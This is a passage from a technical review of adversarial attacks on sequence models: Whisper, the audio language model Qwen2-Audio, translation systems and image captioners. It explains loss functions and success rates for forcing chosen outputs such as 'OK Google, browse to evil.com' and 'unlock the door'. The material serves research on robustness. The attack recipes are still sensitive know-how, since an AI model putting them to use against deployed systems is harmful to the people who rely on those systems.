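For targeted attacks, they adapted Carlini and Wagner's method, with the cross-entropy in place of the CTC loss. The ordinary version had trouble fooling Whisper, and they found that the first token of the target was especially hard to produce. They therefore gave it more weight. If ℓᵢ is the loss of token i and the target has L tokens, the new loss is

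$$\frac{1}{L+\lambda}\Big[(1+\lambda)\,\ell_1+\sum_{i=2}^{L}\ell_i\Big]$$

They set λ to 1, so the first token counts twice. In a ten-token target, its share of the weight rises from 10% to about 18%.

Olivier and Raj don't explain why the first token is harder. One likely reason is that the decoder can use earlier text to predict every token except the first. After "OK Google, browse", for example, "to" would be a likely next word for many decoders whatever the audio contains. The ordinary loss makes the problem worse because it can fall a long way while the first token is still wrong. Carlini and Wagner had dealt with a similar problem in DeepSpeech by giving each character its own weight.

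The paper has no success rate for the unweighted attack, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Success by model size

Every targeted attack had the same target, "OK Google, browse to evil.com". Olivier and Raj started from 17 LibriSpeech clips and allowed 2,000 steps per clip, which took about 25 minutes on Whisper's medium model. Whisper used its default beam search with a width of 5. The table gives their success rates as numbers of clips, along with the average SNR.

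| Model | Parameters | English-only | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 16 of 17, 41.3 dB | 14 of 17, 36.6 dB |
| Base | 74 million | 17 of 17, 38.7 dB | 13 of 17, 35.1 dB |
| Small | 244 million | 14 of 17, 40.0 dB | 9 of 17, 32.0 dB |
| Medium | 769 million | 13 of 17, 40.5 dB | 11 of 17, 29.5 dB |
| Large | 1,550 million | – | 14 of 17, 26.6 dB |

A single clip changes a success rate by about 6 percentage points, so most differences between neighbouring sizes mean little. The gap between English-only and multilingual models is more convincing. Across the four sizes that exist in both versions, the attack succeeded 60 times out of 68 on the English-only models and 47 times out of 68 on the multilingual ones. The multilingual models also needed a louder perturbation at every size. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may provide some protection. These results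 all come from one target sentence, and another target might give a different ranking.

The paper's results for the two largest models are also inconsistent. It counts an attack as successful only if its SNR is above 30 dB, yet it reports that successful attacks averaged 29.5 dB on the medium multilingual model and 26.6 dB on the large one. Including failed attacks in the averages could explain the medium model's figure. For the large model, the three failures would have to average below 11 dB, which means louder noise than the typical starting limit of about 15 dB allows. The large model's 14 reported successes therefore probably include some with an SNR of 30 dB or less.

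Untargeted attacks gave a clearer trend. On 75 clips, with 200 steps and an SNR of 40 dB, the WER was 96% for the tiny multilingual model and 34% for the large one. Random noise as strong as the speech, with 10,000 times the energy of the adversarial perturbation, raised the large model's WER about as much, to 33%. Under attack, the small multilingual model did no better than a SpeechBrain recognizer of similar size trained only on LibriSpeech. Whisper's training data made it more resistant to random noise, but not to this attack.

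### A classifier inside the recognizer

If the user doesn't specify a language, a multilingual Whisper model detects it before transcribing. The decoder's first prediction is a choice among 99 language tokens. A second token then sets the task, either transcription or translation into English, and the text follows. The language detector is therefore a fixed-label classifier that uses the same encoder, decoder and audio input as text generation.

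An attacker who wants Whisper to detect a chosen language minimizes the cross-entropy of a single token. Olivier and Raj attacked the medium model with 100 recordings in each of seven languages, trying to make it detect English, Tagalog or Serbian. They used 30 steps at an SNR of 45 dB. The attack on the same model's transcript used up to 2,000 steps at an average SNR of 29.5 dB, or about 35 times as much noise energy relative to the speech.

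This comparison controls for more than the earlier one between DeepSpeech and a small command classifier, because both attacks target the same network. It suggests that a single label is much easier to change than a sentence. But Olivier and Raj chose the 30 steps and the 45 dB in advance and didn't look for the minimum that would work in either attack. Some of the 2,000 steps also went into making an already successful perturbation quieter. The two attacks used recordings from different collections, and the results for the language attack are word error rates, which don't show how often Whisper chose the intended language.

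The wrong language label raised the WER above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which have little training data. For Czech, Danish and Indonesian, the WER could reach 75% or more. For Italian and English it rose less, by 16 to 60 percentage points. On the languages with little data, the output was mostly a meaningless mixture of the real language and the false one. A single perturbation for all recordings, with Serbian as the target, still raised the WER by 20 to 40 points in every language at an SNR of almost 40 dB.

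One wrong token can do this because Whisper uses it in every later prediction. With CTC, by contrast, choosing another symbol at one frame doesn't change the network's scores at any other frame.

An attacker who makes Whisper detect the wrong language can choose the language label but not the words that appear, so the attack is untargeted with respect to the transcript. To produce a chosen sentence such as "OK Google, browse to evil.com", an attack must get every token right. The language attack also fails if the user specifies the language, because Whisper then skips detection. A closer test would use the same recordings and noise limit to compare a false language, a one-word target and longer targets.

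### Overriding the task

The task token is another choice between fixed options, but the user sets it, so the attacker can't change it directly. Raina and Gales (2024) overrode it with audio in *Controlling Whisper*. They first ran Whisper's medium model in translation mode to get English translations of foreign speech. They then optimized a short piece of audio to play before the speech, so that those translations became likely in transcription mode. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a similar segment that makes Whisper output its end token first.

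The piece of audio is universal, so it has to work on recordings that Raina and Gales didn't use to make it. Their weakest version lasts 0.64 seconds and led to English output for about 43% of French recordings. The strongest lasts 5.12 seconds, has an amplitude limit 100 times as high, and worked for about 98%.

For almost every recording, Whisper either wrote English or continued to transcribe the French, and a stronger attack only changed how many recordings switched to English. In this respect the attack resembles one on a classifier with two labels, although its loss covers every token of the translation.

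Switching the mode didn't guarantee a good translation. For French, the WER against a reference translation was 57.6% under the strongest attack, close to the 55.3% in Whisper's normal translation mode. For Russian, it was 96.8% under attack, compared with 61.6% in normal translation mode, even though about 95% of the output was in English.

### White-box results from 2025 and 2026

Whisper remains vulnerable to attackers who have its gradients. Liao and colleagues used several untargeted attacks on its small model, which had a WER of 4.75% on clean speech. With 50 steps, a standard gradient attack raised the WER to 61%, and a version that also uses gradients from earlier steps raised it to 78%.

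Their own attack reached 75% without adding noise directly to the waveform. It changes a speech encoder's internal representation of the recording and then turns the result back into sound. Ten volunteers transcribed this audio with a WER of only 5.47%, so the words were still clear to people. Olivier and Raj had already recovered part of Whisper's accuracy with randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input.

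Attacks on Whisper were much more effective when the attacker had access to the model. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), four attacks built on CTC recognizers left the WER of Whisper's small model within about 1.5 points of normal.

For chosen sentences, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, found a way to avoid the decoder's loss altogether. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, a language model that receives sound through Whisper's large encoder. The attacker synthesizes speech of the target command and records the encoder's output for it. The search then looks for one perturbation that, when added to any recording, makes the encoder's output point in the same direction as the recorded output at every frame:

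$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}(1-\cos\omega_i)$$

F is the number of frames, and ωᵢ is the angle at frame i between the encoder's output for the altered recording and its output for the synthesized command. The loss is zero when the two outputs have the same direction in every frame. If they match closely enough, the decoder receives nearly the same information as it would from the synthesized command, so the attacker doesn't need the decoder's parameters or gradients.

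Ziv and colleagues made a separate perturbation for each of three commands and tested each one on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections. The output matched "unlock the door" exactly for 92.6% of recordings on average and "I will delete your data" for 91.5%. "Hey Qwen" reached 72.8%, even though the researchers accepted alternative spellings of the name. Random noise with the same amplitude limit never produced any of the commands.

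These targets have at most five words, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works for long sentences. Ziv and colleagues also ran an attack with the usual token-by-token loss, but they compared the two attacks only on computing time. The token-by-token attack took 7 minutes and 28 seconds for 1,000 steps, while the attack on the encoder took 2 minutes and 2 seconds.

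## Translation and summarization with text as input

Translation and summarization models produce open-ended output, but their text input is hard to alter subtly. An attacker can change thousands of audio samples in a recording by tiny amounts, whereas a sentence may have only a dozen words, and the smallest possible change to it, a different letter, is visible to a reader.

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) used white-box access to attack recurrent models that translate English into German or shorten a news sentence to a headline, writing one word at a time. They considered merely changing the output too easy, because their method could always do it and the changed word might be an unimportant "the". They chose two goals that were harder than this but less demanding than forcing the model to produce a complete chosen sentence. One was to change the word at every output position,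 and the other was to make chosen keywords appear anywhere in the output.

### Every position, or a keyword anywhere

Let $s_t$ be the word at position t of the original output, which has M words, and let $z_t^{(y)}$ be the score of word y at that position once the input has changed. The loss for changing every position is

$$L_{\text{positions}}=\sum_{t=1}^{M}\max\Big(-\epsilon,\;z_t^{(s_t)}-\max_{y\neq s_t}z_t^{(y)}\Big)$$

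Each term is positive while the original word has the highest score, and it stops decreasing once another word's score exceeds the original's by ε. This is a classifier's untargeted margin loss, applied at every output position.

The paper describes this goal as an output that shares no words with the original, but the loss and the success test compare only words at the same position. Changing "floods on yangtze river continue" to "severe floods on yangtze river continue" would therefore count as a success, because the added word shifts all the others by one position. In a milder published example, the headline "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" became "a vision for the world", which passes the test although both contain "a", "the" and "world".

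For keywords, the attacker doesn't care where each word appears, so the loss uses whichever position is easiest. With a set K of keywords $k_i$, it is

$$L_{\text{keywords}}=\sum_{i=1}^{|K|}\min_{t}\;m_t\Big(\max\big(-\epsilon,\;\max_{y\neq k_i}z_t^{(y)}-z_t^{(k_i)}\big)\Big)$$

The mask $m_t$ returns infinity if a keyword already has the highest score at position $t$, and otherwise returns its input unchanged.

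Without the mask, the search can try to place two keywords at the same position. Suppose the attacker wants "police" and "arrest". At position 2, "police" has the top score of 5.0 and "arrest" scores 4.8, while at position 3 "arrest" trails the top score by 1.0. The gap for "arrest" is smaller at position 2, but raising its score there would displace "police". The mask excludes position 2, so the search tries to place "arrest" at position 3. Taken literally, the formula also excludes position 2 for "police", which is already in place there. In the paper's explanation, the mask applies only to the remaining keywords, so a program has to drop each keyword from the sum once it is in place.

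### Keeping the input made of real words

Most changes to a word's embedding produce a vector that matches no real word, as in Papernot and colleagues' attack on film reviews. Cheng and colleagues tried to fix this by replacing each altered embedding with that of the nearest real word after the search had finished, but the method failed on all 100 sentences they tested with keyword targets.

Their attack instead solves

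$$\min_\delta\;L(x+\delta)+\lambda_1\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2+\lambda_2\sum_i\min_{w\in W}\|x_i+\delta_i-w\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad x_i+\delta_i\in W$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of input word i, $\delta_i$ is the change to it, and W is the set of embeddings of real words. The final condition requires a real word in every position. To enforce it, the program replaces each embedding with the nearest one in W after every step, so the next gradient is computed for a sentence the attacker could submit.

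The term with λ₁, called the group lasso, limits how many words change. A squared penalty would leave small changes to nearly every word, and many of those words would turn into other words. The group lasso shortens every change by a fixed amount and sets changes shorter than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.5, a change of length 2 shrinks to 1.5 and a change of length 0.3 disappears, leaving the original word.

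The term with λ₂ penalizes distance from the nearest real word. It makes the search less likely to enter regions with few embeddings, where a long move back to a real word could undo the search's progress. The penalty is zero once every embedding matches a real word.

### Results by number of keywords

The summarization inputs from Gigaword, a collection of news text, averaged 30.1 words, and the sentences for translation averaged 11.5.

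| Goal | Summarization success | Words changed | Translation success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every position differs | 86.0% | 2.17 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.04 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 4.96 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.86 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

On two other summarization datasets, the attack changed every position in the summary in 85.2% and 84.2% of cases by altering two to three input words. It placed three keywords in the summary in about 38% of cases.

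Three keywords succeed together 43.0% of the time. If each were an independent task with a 99.8% chance of success, the rate would be more than 99%, so the keywords interfere with one another. Three-keyword attacks succeeded more often in translation, but they changed nearly half the words in an average sentence.

The published examples also raise doubts about whether a successful attack shows that the model made an error. To get "police arrest" into a headline about North Korea, the attack replaced "korea" with "detectives" and "entering" with "apprehended". The model then wrote "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages", which is a reasonable summary of the altered sentence. In the translation example, the target was "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits"), and the altered English sentence contained the word "dog", for which "Hund" is a correct translation.

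Cheng and colleagues argue that their changes preserve meaning because a sentiment classifier gave a different result for only 2.2% of 500 altered sentences, but a sentence can keep its sentiment while its subject changes from a country to detectives. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. On one dataset, it rose from 102 to 114 when the attack aimed to change every position in the output, and to 352 when it aimed to make two keywords appear there. The larger rise suggests that those altered sentences were much less natural.

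### When the changed translation is correct

In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) turned this problem into a general criticism of attacks on translation. If an edit changes the meaning of the source, the translation should change too. They therefore required an attack to preserve the source's meaning while destroying the translation's, and proposed a measure that accounts for both.

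Let y be a human reference translation, $y_M$ the model's translation of the original source, and $\hat y_M$ its translation of the altered source. With s as a similarity score between 0 and 1, the relative damage to the translation is

$$d_{\text{tgt}}=\frac{s(y,y_M)-s(y,\hat y_M)}{s(y,y_M)}$$

or zero if the translation did not get worse. The attack's score is $s_{\text{src}}+d_{\text{tgt}}$, where $s_{\text{src}}$ is the similarity between the original and altered sources. A total above 1 means that the translation lost more than the source did. For example, if the translation's similarity to the reference falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the damage is 0.25. The attack succeeds if the source similarity is 0.87, for a total of 1.12, and fails if it is 0.70.

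To choose a similarity score, Michel and colleagues compared three automatic measures with human ratings of sentence pairs. chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, correlated best with the ratings, at 0.586 for French and 0.497 for English. The more common BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, reached 0.415 and 0.357.

They then compared three versions of a white-box attack that changes up to three words. One version allows any replacement, one allows only the ten words with the closest embeddings, and one swaps neighbouring letters inside a word. The results below are for a recurrent French-to-English model that treats whole words as units.

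| Allowed change | Source similarity | Damage to translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| One of ten nearest words | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Swapped letters | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

Unrestricted replacement does the most damage to the translation, but it harms the source just as much. In one example, it changed "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") to "construisant faire cela ?", replacing "why" with "building". Swapping letters instead gave "Puorquoi", which a French reader would still understand. Letter swapping was the only version with an average total above 1 for every model and language pair.

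However, chrF favours the swapped-letter version because a word with two swapped letters still shares most of its characters with the original. Michel and colleagues acknowledge that for Czech and German another measure, METEOR, rates the nearest-word version as closer to the source. The correlation between chrF and human ratings of the source was also only 0.38 for swapped letters, compared with about 0.60 for the other two versions, so the ranking is least reliable for the attack that ranked first.

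Preserving meaning also mattered when Michel and colleagues used the attacks for training. Training a model entirely on sources with swapped letters reduced the damage from the same kind of attack from 23.6% to 15.7% for French, with almost no loss of quality on normal text. Training on unrestricted replacements lowered quality on normal text and gave no protection against swapped letters. The researchers suggest that many of these altered sources no longer matched the reference translations used in training.

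Changing words in the input is much more likely to change the correct output in translation than in classification. A film review can lose several words and still be negative, so its correct label stays the same. A translation has to reflect nearly every word of the source, so most word replacements change the correct translation. An edit that fairly tests a classifier may therefore not be a fair test of a translation model.

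### Are sequence models intrinsically more robust?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that sequence models are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers. They argue that forcing a complete chosen sentence is harder than forcing a label, that some sentences may be impossible for a model to produce, and that people notice a changed word more easily than slightly changed pixels. They attribute the difference in robustness to sequence models having discrete input and almost unlimited possible outputs, while image classifiers have continuous input and at most 1,000 labels.

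This comparison changes both the type of input and the type of output, so it can't show which one makes the attack harder. Their second reason concerns only the input and would apply equally to a text classifier. Papernot and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier with only two labels, yet flipping a label required changing an average of 13% of the words. Placing one keyword in a summary required changing about 7%. The attacks used different search methods, so this doesn't show that the summarizer is weaker, but having few labels clearly doesn't make a text classifier easy to attack with a few edits.

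Speech recognizers also output sequences, but their input is continuous. With white-box access, Qin and colleagues made Lingvo output the exact target sentence in all 1,000 attempts. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that 52 of 60 targeted attacks succeeded in one test on translated speech. Seq2Sick, which attacks text input, only had to place three keywords anywhere in a headline, but it succeeded for fewer than half of the headlines. This suggests that discrete input is the main obstacle, although the models and search methods also differ.

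Cheng and colleagues also found that the one-keyword attack had a 17% lower success rate on a transformer that splits words into pieces than on the recurrent model.

### Can an attacker reach every sentence?

He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, changed the type of input while keeping the model and the target sentences the same. Their models write replies in a conversation. They did not require the input to resemble an existing sentence and tested only whether any input leads to the target. They trained one model on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system and tested it with 500 normal targets and 1,000 malicious ones, such as "shut up". The model had already produced the normal targets by greedy decoding on test data, so an input was known to exist for each of them.

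When He and Glass let gradient descent set the input embeddings to any values, the greedy output matched 95% of the normal targets. A version that encouraged inputs corresponding to single words matched 63.4%. After they replaced each of those inputs with the nearest actual word, the output matched none of the 500 targets. Cheng and colleagues' first method failed in the same way.

A better search recovered most of the loss. For each input position in turn, it uses the gradient to select 100 promising words, tries them all and keeps the best. It makes up to 50 passes over the sentence from each of ten random starting points. This reached 82.8% of the normal targets with real words. The model could also produce the other 17.2%, so the remaining failures came from the search.

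The malicious targets were much harder to produce. Even with freely adjustable embeddings, the model produced only 7.2% of them, and with real words it produced none. The model also produced none of the 500 targets made of random words. The model and type of input were the same as for the normal targets, so success depends heavily on the target sentence. He and Glass suggest that it is hard to make the decoder produce ungrammatical text because it works much like a language model. A failed search doesn't prove that the model can't produce a sentence, but these results support the claim by Cheng and colleagues that some outputs may be impossible to produce.

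The training data also affect how many malicious targets a model produces. A model trained on film subtitles, which contain many insults, produced up to 6.6% of them with greedy decoding.

He and Glass also considered decoders that choose each word at random according to its probability. They counted a target as a hit if its average log-probability per word was at least as high as the model's average on real replies, and if the input was about as natural as ordinary text. On the Ubuntu data, 49.2% of the malicious targets met both conditions for the model with attention. When every word of the target had to meet the threshold, the share fell to 10.2%.

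A hit is still very unlikely to appear in a given conversation. For one of the Ubuntu models, the threshold corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 52 per word. "I will kill you" has four words plus the end token, so at the threshold its probability is 1 in 52⁵, or about 1 in 380 million.

In translation, unlike conversation, the source largely determines the output. An attacker who wants a particular German sentence can usually start by submitting its English translation, which makes the sentence easy to produce. It is harder to produce that sentence from an unrelated source without changing what the source means.

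### Copying a commercial translator

The attacks by Cheng and colleagues need gradients, which commercial translation services don't provide. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, used only the final text returned by such services. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to the services of Google, Bing and Systran and trained their own models to reproduce the German translations. On a standard test, each copy's BLEU score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was within 0.6 points of the original's. They estimated that the data could cost as little as $10.

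Wallace and colleagues then ran white-box attacks on the copies and submitted the resulting sentences to the real services. If $e_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$, replacing it with $e'$ changes the loss by approximately $(e'-e_i)^\top\nabla_{e_i}L$. The $e_i$ term is the same for every replacement, so the program ranks the whole vocabulary by $e'^\top\nabla_{e_i}L$. Because this ranking is approximate, the program tests the best 50 candidates at each position and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.

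One goal of Wallace and colleagues was to flip a single word of the translation to its antonym. The loss is the cross-entropy of the new word at the position of the old one, so the attack treats one step of the decoder as a classifier with the vocabulary as its labels. They prohibited the program from inserting the English equivalent of the antonym or its synonyms, so that it could not succeed just by adding a word for the model to translate, as when "dog" produces "Hund".

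| Service | Input tokens changed | Flips on the copy | Share of those flips that transferred | Share of all inputs that fooled the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10.1% | 87.5% | 22.0% | about 19% |
| Bing | 10.7% | 79.5% | 12.0% | about 10% |
| Systran | 13.3% | 77.0% | 23.0% | about 18% |

The transfer rate counts only attacks that worked on the copy. The last column is this rate multiplied by the success rate on the copy. In one example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in an English sentence made Google translate the temperature as "22°C".

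Wallace and colleagues also worked backwards from the target output, as Zheng and colleagues later did with speech. They started with a source text that already produced the desired translation and kept replacing its words as long as the translation stayed the same. The resulting input can look like nonsense but still produce an offensive translation. On the copies, they could change between 29% and 37% of the tokens, and between 11.0% and 17.5% of the successful attacks transferred.

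To test whether copying Google's translation service helped, the researchers also made attacks on an ordinary translation model trained on public data. Only 8.8% of these worked on Google's service, about half the rate for attacks made on the copy. An attacker doesn't need to know the service's parameters, but it helps to have a model that makes similar mistakes.

Some phrases worked on many different source texts. Adding "Siehe" ("see") seven times to the end of a sentence made Systran's output almost unrelated to its usual translation, with a BLEU score of 5.46 between the two. Adding seven random tokens instead gave scores of about 60. Another phrase made Bing omit the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 tests. These attacks resemble the universal audio perturbations for speech recognizers, but the added text is plainly visible.

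As a defence, Wallace and colleagues had the translator return a slightly different translation, chosen to mislead anyone who trained a copy on it. In a test with their own models, this cut the transfer rate from 38% to 27% at the strongest setting, but it also made the translator slower and slightly less accurate. Some transfer would probably still remain, because two models trained on separate halves of the same data shared 11.5% of successful attacks.

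### Translation attacks in 2025 and 2026

*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) treats translation as classification with an infinite number of labels, one for each correct translation. Its attack uses only the final output. On services from Baidu, Alibaba and Google, it reduced BLEU by up to 64% and chrF by up to 62%, with a similarity of up to 0.881 between the original and altered source texts. The analogy is incomplete because a classifier's input usually has only one correct label, while a source text can have many correct translations, so a different translation is not necessarily wrong.

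Two newer methods aim to create harder tests for translation systems. They score each translation against the altered source instead of the original reference translation, so a correct translation doesn't automatically look wrong when the alteration changes the source's meaning. This avoids the main problem that Michel and colleagues identified.

In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026), Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues use the gradient of a model that predicts how hard a text is to translate. One version of their method first replaces tokens to make the text harder, even if it becomes nonsense, and then replaces more tokens to make it fluent again. The original meaning can disappear completely, as when "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today".

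On 200 texts and five target languages, this version lowered an automatic quality score from 0.93 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect translation. The score fell by 0.13 for NLLB, an open translation model, and by 0.11 for Gemini-3-Flash, a more capable general language model. The evidence from human ratings is weaker. On a scale of 1 to 5, the rated quality of NLLB's translations fell from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping confidence intervals. The rated grammaticality of the English source texts fell much further, from 4.0 to 2.4, so some of the translation errors may come from sources that people would also find hard to understand.

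Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to rewrite English texts so that machine translators do worse on them. The training rewarded lower estimated translation quality, correct grammar, similar length and a minimum similarity in meaning. After too much training, the model got its reward by repeating a few phrases, and "high high" appeared 1,965 times. Zogaj and colleagues therefore used an earlier version, which lowered the average quality score for Italian translations from 0.74 to 0.54 on texts it had not seen in training.

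Ten native German speakers rated NLLB's German translations of the originals and the rewrites, although the training had used only Italian. On a scale of 1 to 100, translation quality fell from 56.5 to 41.3, while the grammaticality of the English fell by only 2.6 points and its naturalness by 7.1. This is better evidence that machine translators have difficulty with readable text. But the rewrites use slang and idioms such as "slumming it", which may be difficult for human translators too, and the study includes no human translations for comparison.

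## Image captioning and text recognition

The models that Seq2Sick attacks differ from an image classifier in both input and output, so image captioning is a better test of the output's effect. A captioner takes a picture, which an attacker can change by tiny amounts, and returns a sentence. Many captioners also process the picture with a network originally designed as a classifier. If a captioner is harder to attack than that classifier, the sentence output is the most likely reason.

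### A whole caption as the target

In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked the captioner Show-and-Tell with white-box access. Its encoder, the image classification network Inception-v3, turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a recurrent decoder then writes the caption one word at a time.

They tried two losses. One is the cross-entropy of the target caption, as in the attacks on Lingvo and Whisper. The other gives each word a classifier's margin loss:

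$$L_{\text{caption}}=\sum_{t=2}^{N-1}\max\Big(-\epsilon,\;\max_{k\neq S_t}z_t^{(k)}-z_t^{(S_t)}\Big)$$

Here $S_1$ is a start symbol, $S_N$ is the end token, and $z_t^{(k)}$ is the score of word k at position t. Each target word has to score at least ε higher than every other word, and Chen and colleagues set ε to 1. The printed sum leaves out the end token, so this loss, unlike the cross-entropy, doesn't penalize a caption that continues after the last target word.

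Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. As targets, they used captions that Show-and-Tell had produced for other pictures, because a captioner trained without passive sentences may be unable to write one. They counted a full-caption attack as successful only if the output matched the target exactly. For keyword targets, they used the loss that Seq2Sick later applied to translation.

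The table gives the average L2 length of successful perturbations for pixel values between 0 and 1. These are half the published figures because those are for pixel values between −1 and 1.

| Target | Success, margin loss | L2 | Success, cross-entropy | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full caption | 95.8% | 1.11 | 95.4% | 0.93 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 0.79 | 99.2% | 0.66 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 1.18 | 96.9% | 1.01 |
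| Three keywords | 96.0% | 1.31 | 95.7% | 1.06 |

The choice of loss hardly affected the success rate, but the cross-entropy attacks on full captions needed 16% less distortion. The margin of 1 may be the reason, since it makes the search continue after the target words have the highest scores.

Making a captioner produce two or three keywords took more distortion than making it produce a full caption. Any image that produces the full caption also produces the keywords in it, so the smallest perturbation for the keywords can't be larger. The extra distortion must therefore come from the search or from the particular targets. When the target is a full caption, the attacker can feed the decoder the target's earlier words from the start. When only keywords are specified, the rest of the sentence is unknown, so the attack feeds in the captioner's current output and updates it every five steps.

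The 95.8% success rate also depends on the choice of targets. Chen and colleagues didn't test captions that Show-and-Tell would be unlikely to write, and He and Glass later had far less success making their dialogue model produce unlikely sentences.

### The same network as a classifier

Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 perturbation of 0.96 to make the Inception-v3 classifier return a randomly chosen ImageNet label. Getting a full chosen caption from a model that uses the same network's features took 0.93 or 1.11, depending on the loss. The two attacks therefore required about the same amount of distortion.

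This comparison is only approximate. The pictures come from different collections, and a typical caption such as "A woman brushing her teeth in a bathroom" may be an easier target than a random ImageNet label. The distortion also depends on how thoroughly the attacker searches. In *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2018) ran a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on an Inception-v3 classifier. The average perturbation, on the same scale, was 0.98 with three attempts to find the best loss weight and 0.34 with five, and the attack always reached the target label in both cases. A more thorough search might reduce the captioning figures too, but Chen and colleagues had already searched for a good weight for each picture.

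Chen and colleagues conclude that captioning models are inherently harder to attack than classifiers. They argue that each possible caption is like a separate label, so the attacker has to hit one of an almost infinite number. They tested this by altering 800 ImageNet pictures with two standard attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, to make the Inception-v3 classifier return a randomly chosen label. Both attacks always worked on the classifier. When the Show-and-Tell model captioned the altered pictures, it mentioned the label or a broader term, such as "food" for "broccoli", for only 22.4% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack and 34.5% of those from the iterated method.

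This experiment tests whether an attack on a classifier carries over to a captioner, not which of the two is harder to attack. The attacker optimized the classifier's scores and ignored the decoder. The captioner's copy of Inception-v3 had also been trained further on captions, so its parameters probably differed from the classifier's. Chen and colleagues don't report how often Show-and-Tell mentions the correct label of an unaltered ImageNet picture, so it is unclear how low 22.4% is. Their attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time when they used a loss designed for captions, which counts against the claim in Seq2Sick that sequence models are intrinsically more robust than image classifiers.

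Some of the pictures altered to fool Show-and-Tell also affected another captioner, Show-Attend-and-Tell. In one example, Show-and-Tell wrote the target, "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and the other model wrote "A man on a surfboard in the air". Chen and colleagues measured the similarity between captions with BLEU-1, which scores word overlap from 0 to 1. At the strongest setting, the second model's captions scored 0.534 against the targets. The two models' captions for the same unaltered pictures scored 0.649 against each other, so 0.534 is fairly close to the best an attacker could expect. However, these attacks needed about ten times as much distortion as the ordinary ones.

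### Captions with open positions

An attacker may care about only some of the words in a caption. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, fixed the words at certain positions and left the others open. In "a _ cat", for example, the third word has to be "cat", but the second can be anything. This is stricter than a keyword attack, where "cat" can appear anywhere.

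They treat the open words as latent variables, which are unknown quantities that a method has to estimate or sum over. If $S_O$ is the set of fixed words and $S_H$ is a way of filling the open positions, then

$$\Pr(S_O\mid x+\delta)=\sum_{S_H}\Pr(S_O,S_H\mid x+\delta)$$

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, three open positions can be filled in 10¹² ways. Xu and colleagues make the sum over these completions manageable with generalized expectation maximization (GEM), which alternates between two steps. The program first holds the picture fixed and estimates, from left to right, how likely each word is at each open position. It then changes the picture to make the completed captions more likely, weighting them by these estimates. It keeps only the three most likely words at each open position, so three positions have 27 combinations.

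This sum has the same weakness as the CTC loss. Suppose the word after "a" is "black" with probability 0.4 and "white" or "small" with probability 0.3 each. If "dog" always follows "black" and "cat" always follows the other two, "a _ cat" has a total probability of 0.6. But the most probable single caption is "a black dog", so the attack fails.

Xu and colleagues' other method fills the open positions with a single completion, choosing the most likely word at each step. It then searches for the strongest rival caption and increases the target's lead over it. Finding the best rival exactly would take too much computation, as it did for DeepSpeech, so they build one greedily, word by word.

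Both methods were tested on Show-Attend-and-Tell, a captioning model whose decoder receives information from the image at every step. The tests used 1,000 images, with five target captions for each. An attack succeeded if every fixed word appeared at its chosen position.

| Fixed words | Success, GEM | L2 | Success, rival caption | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89.1% | 3.03 | 85.0% | 5.25 |
| Two | 86.2% | 3.56 | 73.1% | 5.68 |
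| Three | 89.2% | 3.66 | 70.8% | 5.87 |
| All but three | 56.0% | 4.86 | 75.3% | 5.87 |
| All but two | 75.9% | 4.69 | 84.7% | 5.71 |
| All but one | 91.5% | 4.50 | 91.3% | 5.46 |
| All | 99.3% | 4.28 | 98.1% | 5.17 |

With GEM, specifying the whole caption took only 41% more distortion than specifying one word. The distortion needed for an exact match therefore grows much more slowly than the number of words, and far more slowly than the number of possible captions.

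Leaving three words open cut GEM's success rate from 99.3% to 56.0%, even though any picture that produces the full caption also satisfies the version with gaps. An attacker who wants a partial caption would do better to fill the gaps with words the model might write and then target the full caption. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the uncertainty that open words create for the words after them. The "black dog" problem may also contribute, since the method that commits to one completion did better with two or three gaps. But it can't fully explain the drop, because GEM did better when only a few words were fixed.

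The distortion figures depend heavily on one setting, the penalty for changing the picture. Increasing it tenfold cut GEM's average distortion for full captions from 4.28 to 1.69, while the success rate fell only from 99.3% to 94.0%. That drop in distortion is larger than the difference between any two rows of the table.

### Where the picture enters the decoder

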